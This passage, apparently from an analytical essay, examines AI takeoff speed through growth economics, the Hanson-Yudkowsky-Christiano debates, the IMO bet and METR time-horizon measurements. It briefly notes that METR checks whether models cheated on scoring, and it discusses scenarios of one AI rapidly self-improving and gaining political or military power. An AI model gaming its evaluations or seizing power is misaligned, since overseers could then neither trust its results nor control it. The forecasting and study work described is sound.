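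Hanson's extrapolation would fail the test. He describes a possible transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, with growth first rising noticeably in 2041. Under his formula, output would grow by only about 60% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The new mode would grow steadily throughout, but too little of the economy would depend on it at first for its growth to be noticeable in total output.

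Critics of the test object that gradual progress in AI could produce a sudden rise in output for the same reason. Replying to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple case where AI output adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. AI output was almost nothing four years earlier, so total output has already doubled over those four years and the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but put most of that probability on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast.

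Output figures can also fail to reflect changes that matter more than growth. European states had conquered large parts of the Americas by 1700, when world output was still growing by less than 1% a year. An AI system could gain political or military power before it had much effect on the economy. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses a measure closer to capability, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them.

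### When a technology does its own research

Kremer's loop ran through people, because better technology fed more potential inventors. In the last century families became smaller as they became richer, which weakened the loop. AI that can do research could restore it, since better AI would mean more or faster researchers. Economists often describe such research feedback with a formula like this:

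growth rate of A = k × R^p × A^(−b)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent p is usually 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At p = 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent b measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves.

If AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to A, then R can be replaced by A:

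growth rate of A = k × A^(p − b)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(b − p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this is 0.93, so progress accelerates. At p = 0.5 and b = 1, it is 1.41, so progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one year:

| Exponents | Research effort stays fixed | Research effort rises with A |
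|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, b = 0.5 | 75 years | 7.5 years |
| p = 0.5, b = 1 | 1,023 years | 75 years |

Fairly small differences in the exponents change the result tenfold. Feedback matters a great deal even when it is too weak to cause an explosion. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a thousandfold improvement takes 75 years instead of 1,000.

These results assume that doubling A doubles research effort. If research also needs computing power or physical experiments that grow more slowly, effort might rise only with the square root of A. The exponent then becomes b − p/2, and in the case where progress had been accelerating, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

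### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Measurements of research productivity help estimate these exponents. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially across many industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of components on computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is equivalent to research productivity falling by about 6.8% a year, a figure from an earlier version of the paper reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

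Moore's law held only because companies kept hiring more researchers. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1970s level, progress would have slowed. This is a serious objection to extrapolating a smooth technological trend without asking what sustained it.

But falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold fall takes a little over forty years. Over that time, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Constant growth in the formula requires R^p to rise as fast as A^b, so b was about a fifth of p. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated, but a chip twice as dense did not do the work of twice as many chip designers.

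The returns to research look much worse for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, draw on Bloom and colleagues for values equivalent to p = 1 and b = 3. With these values, if research effort only kept pace with the stock of ideas, each doubling of that stock would take four times as long as the last. However, the stock of ideas is an abstract quantity, and in one version of their model, doubling it makes machines about 17 times as productive. The size of b means little without knowing how much doubling the stock of ideas adds to research effort. An estimate of b from economic data therefore can't simply be applied to general intelligence, and Yudkowsky disputes whether past returns to human thought are a good guide at all.

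### Why most loops don't run away

In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Hanson said that economic models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory drive each other to very rapid growth but rarely do in practice. He thought people with a background in technology or computer science were more likely than those with a background in economics to find a hard takeoff plausible.

Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and electric motors drove the factories that made more motors. Each technology helped to produce itself, but neither made growth accelerate without limit. A lecture write-up on the blog survival8 (2026) suggests that such technologies kept growth at about 2% a year when it might otherwise have slowed, and that AI could do the same for another fifty years.

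*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that some loops do transform growth, when machines replace whatever had been holding it back. Its example is the industrial revolution, and it draws on a 2025 study of Britain by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Before industry, land limited production because it supplied food, fuel and animal feed. From 1750 Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. But rents stayed almost flat, so production must have come to depend less on land. The post attributes this to coal and steam power replacing energy that had come from plants and animals.

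Labour may now limit growth as land did then. An economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise more people, so machines that replaced workers could remove the main limit on growth. But according to the post, labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s, and nobody has seriously measured how much labour AI's own supply chain requires. The historical case is also disputed. Christiano doubted that the timing of fossil-fuel use fits the acceleration, and Garfinkel thought coal mattered little until the nineteenth century, after growth had already begun to rise.

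### Tasks that are slow to automate

Jones and Tonetti's model explains how rapid automation could have small economic effects for a long time. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so the scarcest tasks, or weak links, limit total output. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

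Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by less than 1%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Cognitive work makes up an estimated third of the economy, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, infinite productivity in cognitive work would more than triple output. The calculation holds the other tasks at their old level, although displaced workers could move into them, so it probably understates the gain.

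Automation reaches more tasks and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback under two assumptions. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% a year in 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

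The difference comes from the same kind of comparison as in the research feedback formula. In the version where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if

(p / b) × e > 1

Here e is the percentage by which output per person rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. With p/b at one third, the business version has e = 2.85 and a result of 0.95, just too low for an explosion. The computer version has e = 6.18 and a result of 2.06, which is high enough. That explosion would still be gradual by Christiano's test, because in a simplified version of the model each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

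These forecasts depend on a doubtful measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American industries had automated in each period. They calculate from its answers that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) reports 13% growth in 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, a figure perhaps taken from a later draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, believing that automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

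Weak links are a better argument for delayed economic effects than for slow progress in AI itself. A system could outperform people at every cognitive task while output rose by less than a fifth, because physical work would still limit production. The dangers could come sooner. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can be very costly, so an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could already help someone attack the financial system.

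Research also has weak links, such as choosing which hypothesis to test or waiting for an experiment to finish. If Jones and Tonetti's formula applied to research, infinite productivity on tasks that make up 90% of its cost would make research only 2.7 times as productive at σ = 0.3. At 99%, the gain would be about sevenfold, and at 100% the formula sets no limit. The speed-up that AI laboratories measure in their own work could therefore stay modest for years and then rise steeply as the last few tasks are automated.

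## Arguments over whether general intelligence resembles these systems

The historical records can guide forecasts of AI only if minds improve roughly as technologies and economies do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Christiano has since made his own arguments for gradual progress.

### Apes, humans and the design of the brain

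Hanson's case depends on the brain having so many specialised parts that no single improvement matters much. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution, which the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by comparing three primates. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys, but humans do mathematics and build spaceships.

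It also happened quickly by evolutionary standards. The intermediate steps between chimpanzees and humans took about seven million years, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the roughly seventy years of AI research would be about one year. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced, since the two histories need not run in proportion.

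Hanson attributes the human advantage to culture. Yudkowsky (2017) recalls in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson called the change in the brain a one-time gain that let people accumulate knowledge. If so, most of human power came later, from thousands of years of small discoveries, and AI can't repeat the gain because it already has access to what people have written down.

Yudkowsky answers that people also need a suitable brain to learn from each other, and a chimpanzee raised among books doesn't become an engineer. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting other humans. The same brains can also design nuclear power stations, which no ancestor needed to do. Evolution changes few genes at a time, so he concludes that a fairly small change in design can open up many fields at once.

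*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also uses human evolution to estimate whether intelligence becomes harder to improve as it grows. If each advance had needed ten times as much natural selection as the last, *Homo sapiens* would have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it didn't. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument extremely oversimplified. The timing is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns in that stretch of evolution, but engineers don't search for designs as evolution does, so their returns could be better or worse.

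*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) explains the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans differently. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so simple changes that would have improved it could go unmade for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the systems are still weak.

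This explains well why the jump may not recur, but it also implies that simple and very powerful changes to a mind exist. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought such changes probably exist, and that the main uncertainty was whether AI developers would overlook them.

Developers can evidently miss an important change for years. Companies had strong commercial reasons to look for better language models before 2017, but they still lacked the Transformer. The example is only a partial test, because the Transformer was worth about four years of average progress when it arrived, far less than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

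### A system that improves the improver

All the progress recorded so far was made by people whose brains had much the same ability. Farming, science and computers made later discoveries easier, but as Yudkowsky points out, nobody could use them to enlarge their own brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent by getting more hardware or improving its own software, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in the human record.

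One of his examples, which Alexander quotes, concerns Moore's law. Chip density used to double about every 18 months. If researchers thought a million times as fast as people do, they would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds, so it would be odd for them to still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. This is a strong objection to treating a historical doubling time as a law of nature, but it is weaker as a forecast because factories and experiments wouldn't run a million times as fast.

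Hanson replies that people have been improving their means of improvement all along. Some tools help to make better tools, which then help to improve the first ones, and such cycles are an ordinary part of growth. In the 2008 debate, he counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in secret, use them to improve each other, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them.

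Engelbart's team had a head start in self-improving tools, but that was not enough for it to race ahead. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He focuses on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and he thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

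The Engelbart case shows that a team can have much better tools than its rivals and still not pull ahead, but it is a poor test of a machine that does the thinking itself. A mouse and a text editor speed up a small part of an engineer's work, and the engineer still has to work out what to build. An AI that took over nearly all of an engineer's work would also do most of the work of improving itself, whereas Engelbart's team still had to do almost all the work of improving its tools.

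### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the dispute as one about returns on investment, namely whether an AI that puts its intelligence into improving itself gets back enough extra intelligence to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

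| Value of k | Yudkowsky's name | What happens to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each improvement yields less than the last, and progress stalls |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy |
| Well above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself far faster than the rest of the world can |

Improvement would fizzle if performance grew only with the logarithm of effort. Suppose a million units of work improve an AI by 6 units, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Adding those 6 units to the million raises the logarithm to only 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky attributes the combustion case roughly to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that it represented him fairly. The main evidence for that case is that the world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially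 for decades.

Christiano objects that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it, so research should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky thinks this misunderstands feedback, because a pile with k at 0.999 behaves completely differently from one at 1.001. The arithmetic partly supports both of them. This is the total number of neutrons that a single starting neutron produces, counting itself:

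| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

The two piles are hard to tell apart for the first hundred generations, but by the ten-thousandth they differ by a factor of about 22,000. How sudden the divergence looks depends on how long a generation lasts. A thousand rounds of AI improvement would take 83 years at one a month and less than 17 hours at one a minute.

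The first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much timing matters. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that break down after a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow steps in AI research, such as large training runs, could similarly slow progress for as long as it depends on them.

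Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium, and Alexander doubts that the comparison helps. Alexander argues that neutrons are lost when they escape from the pile, but an AI keeps its improvements, so any system that can reliably improve itself will eventually improve a great deal. He thinks the important question is whether the next breakthrough takes more or less time than the last, which also determines the outcome in economists' models of research feedback.

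Alexander also disputes that AI research has to be all or nothing. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't. An AI system could similarly do two-thirds of the research without being able to do the rest. Progress would jump only if AI improved over a wide range of ability without contributing anything more to research, and then a system arrived that could do all of it. He sees no particular evidence for such a gap.

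### AlphaGo Zero

Both sides have argued over AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and played at a superhuman level after three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions, which had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

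Yudkowsky saw DeepMind's Go program as evidence against Hanson for several reasons. People had accumulated Go knowledge over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. Hanson expected AI to need specialised components from many companies, but one laboratory had built this system largely from known ideas. The best Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

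Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Useful software usually combines a great many such tools, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He therefore did not expect a final simple tool to suddenly make a machine generally intelligent.

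He also compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. Seismologists already expect an occasional large one, so a single example shouldn't much change their estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A made-up example shows how much stronger the evidence from two cases is than the evidence from one. Suppose 2% of notable AI advances are as large as AlphaGo Zero under one theory, and 10% are under a rival theory. Among 30 advances, the chance of at least one that large is 45% under the first theory and 96% under the second, so seeing one should roughly double the odds in favour of the second. The chance of at least two is 12% under the first and 82% under the second, so seeing two should multiply the odds by nearly seven. Hanson is right that one case is weak evidence, but it isn't negligible.

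Go is also an unusually easy subject for a machine to teach itself. The rules are complete, a program can play any number of games, and every game has a definite winner. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and predicted that his opponents would next argue that AI could not quickly absorb the many facts about the real world that people took centuries to gather.

Language models have since provided mixed evidence for that defence. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated knowledge was very valuable, as Hanson would expect. But one type of network learned law, chemistry and programming through the same training process, without developers having to build a separate component for each subject. That is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. In 2021 he conceded that systems with less sophisticated designs than he had imagined were generalising sooner and more widely than he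 had argued in 2008.

### One system or many services

The AI researcher Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. One service might interpret a request, another suggest ways to carry it out, and a third test the result. Different companies could supply these services. Learning a new task would be a separate service from performing it. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quotes Drexler at length and finds the idea similar to his own, though Hanson's argument is about whether innovations come in large lumps rather than whether tasks do.

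Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that single deep learning networks trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had divided into stages, as in computer vision and language processing. Shah expected separate services to come first because they need less computing power, but thought a unified system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Shah also argued that many services would need similar abilities, such as a broad understanding of the world, and that developing these separately for each service would be wasteful.

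Hanson thought critics like Shah were repeating a mistake Marx and Engels had made about capitalism. Marx and Engels predicted that one firm would come to dominate each industry and that these firms would merge into a few that ran the whole economy. In practice, firms often find it cheaper to buy what they need than to make everything themselves. Hanson accepted that machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but expected systems of much wider scope to need a lot more of it.

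Mathematics has since provided a fairly clear comparison. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six hard problems over two days. In 2022, a former silver medallist, commenting on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, expected AI to win a gold medal with the help of solvers built for particular kinds of problem. A 2024 result in geometry seemed to support this prediction. A language model combined with symbolic methods solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than gold medallists' average of 25.9.

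A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model won gold. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, it attempted the 2025 problems under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI had not built the model for the Olympiad and had used only general-purpose techniques. Specialised systems came first and a general one then overtook them, which is the order Shah predicted.

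Broader measurements support the same conclusion. The test that Mertens and colleagues used covers many subjects, and more computing power raised the best scores much more than it should have if each subject had needed its own innovations. But the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks suggests that a unified system doesn't improve at everything equally.

A weaker form of Drexler's proposal still holds. One network can translate, write programs and prove theorems, but its users can still give it each of those jobs separately, with limited permissions. His claim that safety is easier with narrow tasks doesn't require a different system for every task. Shared networks weaken Hanson's argument about innovation more, because improving one can help with all of its tasks at once, whereas improving a single service helps mainly with that service.

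### The last missing part

Even if innovations are all small, their combined effect can be sudden, as it was with the first nuclear bomb. *Lumpiness*, a page on a wiki about AI forecasting, distinguishes two possibilities. Many small insights might each make an AI slightly better, which seems to be Hanson's view. Or most of them might have no visible effect until the last one is found, just as a machine missing one gear might not work until the gear is added.

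The Chicago pile, which Fermi's team built one layer of uranium at a time, worked in the second way. Fermi had calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th was much like the 56th, and someone who had only watched the instruments would have had no reason to expect anything special from it.

Christiano replies that such gaps rarely last in a crowded field. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and if the worse version would be nearly as valuable, someone will make it first. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits. Investors should therefore fund the intermediate systems first.

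He accepts that individual projects often jump when they fix a crucial fault. He expects such jumps to be much rarer at the frontier, where many well-funded teams have already made the easy improvements. In his view, AlphaGo jumped because computer Go had been a field of small projects until a large laboratory started working on it, and even then the jump equalled only a few years of progress. He expects few such jumps in AI once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

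Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that investors know where to look. A field can be crowded while few people work on the approach that turns out to matter. The Wright brothers, for example, worked on one neglected problem while others spent far more on transport in general. A system with 95% of the necessary parts might also have far less than 95% of the effect. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have had far less effect than humans.

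These examples show that gaps occur, but most come from fields with few competitors, where Christiano expects them. A better counterexample would be a large jump at the frontier of a field that already had many well-funded competitors. The superconductors discovered in 1986 and 1987 may nearly qualify, since physicists had spent decades looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though with far less money than AI developers now spend.

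A system's abilities may also jump at some threshold, even if its technical scores rise smoothly. In the discussion that Alexander summarises, one participant showed that the GPT series of language models had mostly followed the existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the trend had not shown which abilities would appear at which score, so a forecaster could have predicted GPT-3's score without knowing what the model would be able to do.

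Christiano answered that he was willing to make gradualist predictions about anything measurable, including revenue, jobs and scores on other tests, and that critics who rejected all of these should propose something else. That demand is fair, but Gwern's objection still weakens one of the main benefits of smooth progress, which is advance warning. If nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability, people can't tell from even a perfectly smooth graph when to prepare.

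In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. They argue that no single level of capability has special importance, and that reaching AGI would have no immediate effect on the world. Their argument fits what is known about how slowly organisations adopt new technology. It is less convincing for AI research, where a developer could start using a better system immediately.

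### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours in 2021 trying to find a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual increases in model size.

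The bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour in 2025. This provided one bit of evidence (log2(16/8) = 1), so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought failure likely. Christiano had warned that neither of them had studied the matter carefully, so doubling the relative weight may be too much.

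The way the medal was won fits Christiano's view better, because no developer had a monopoly on the ability for even a week. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that a Google model scored 35 out of 42, the same as OpenAI's, and solved the same five problems. Google announced its result two days after OpenAI.

The models also improved through intermediate steps. OpenAI's announcement lists four mathematical tests that its models had mastered in turn. Top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes per problem on the easiest test, 1 and 10 minutes on the next two, and 100 minutes on the last, the Olympiad. Christiano was mainly wrong about the speed of progress, which was much faster than he expected, and that mistake can be explained without a missing last part.

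### Observations that would count against each side

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could in principle observe:

| Disputed premise | Would count against Hanson and Christiano | Would count against Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| General ability needs many specialised parts | Neuroscientists find that the brain mostly uses one uniform way of learning | They find many different mechanisms, each essential to general ability |
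| Wider ability needs a more complex design | AI becomes more general while its design stays simple | Each new field needs its own components |
| Self-improvement outruns ordinary research | Successive rounds of automated research get much shorter within one company | Rounds get longer, or rivals speed up equally |
| Crowded fields leave few gaps | A heavily funded field produces a major ability with no useful forerunner | Weaker, profitable versions come before every major ability |

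When a reader proposed evidence like that in the top two rows of the second column, Hanson agreed it would be the most relevant kind. The brain's design remains unsettled. On the complexity of AI, the record since 2017 tends to support Yudkowsky's view, because most of the improvement in language models came from more computing power and a few general methods. But the software and organisations that train and run these models are far more complex than the networks, and Hanson could reasonably count them as part of the system.

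Yudkowsky's position is harder to test in advance because he expects AI to look fairly ordinary until a system crosses the threshold. As Alexander observes, the world would look the same under Yudkowsky's view and his opponent's until everyone is dead. Successful short-term forecasts by either man therefore lend little support to Yudkowsky's theory, which allows both smooth progress and a sudden end. Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about Hanson, asking what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending.

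In 2021, Christiano expected spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before any takeoff. Yudkowsky doubted it, partly because he thought regulation would keep AI from earning enough. Spending has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so Christiano was right about investment. A large jump at the frontier would now count more heavily against his argument, because he could not easily attribute it to a lack of investment.

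## Measurements of AI's own rate of improvement

The best-known measure of AI models' abilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Optical telecommunications, the fastest-improving technology in Triulzi and Magee's records, improved 1.9-fold a year. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because a time horizon is an unusual unit.

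### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated on the scoring. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers then fit a logistic curve relating success to task length. In terms of odds, the curve is

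odds of success = (h / t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

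From 2019 to early 2025, an exponential trend fitted AI time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months to 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already noted that it may have fallen to four months in 2024. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

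Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes are jumps or steeper trends. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record for each of four measures of AI ability, including METR's horizons, and compared how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best (on a logarithmic scale for the horizons), one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. AI Impacts found the same combination in many older technologies.

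The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training models for these conditions. It also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

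### Where the horizons become unreliable

METR's method requires tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any task in the set, and the researchers have to extrapolate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

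The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

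A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too close to its own staff. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and compares its testers to new employees who don't know the project.

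The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tenfold yearly growth is therefore well supported for software tasks with checkable answers, but much less so for general intelligence.

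### A faster fall in prediction error

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks the improvement of its models by their loss, a measure that doesn't involve tasks. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, before any further training, on company code that the models had not seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model about 0.76, which means that they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

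*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This is a steeper trend, not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. In the nine months after the break, the loss would have fallen by about 0.117, which equals 5.3 years of progress at the old rate. That would have put the models about four and a half years ahead of their trend. The new pace would have to last until late 2027 to put them ten years ahead. Even then, AI Impacts might not count a discontinuity, because it measures each new record separately and the gain would have come in several steps.

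The earlier pace was also unusually slow. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through later training and the switch to reasoning, neither of which this measure captures. From GPT-3.5 to the 2026 model, the loss fell by nearly 0.06 a year on average, and the recent pace is less than three times that. The measurements are also open to technical doubt, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the loss, and tested the models on a fairly small amount of code.

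OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated research. But it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The company also acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Its models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. This supports Gwern's old objection to the gradualists, that a smooth technical trend is little help in predicting what a model will be able to do.

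### Paid freelance work

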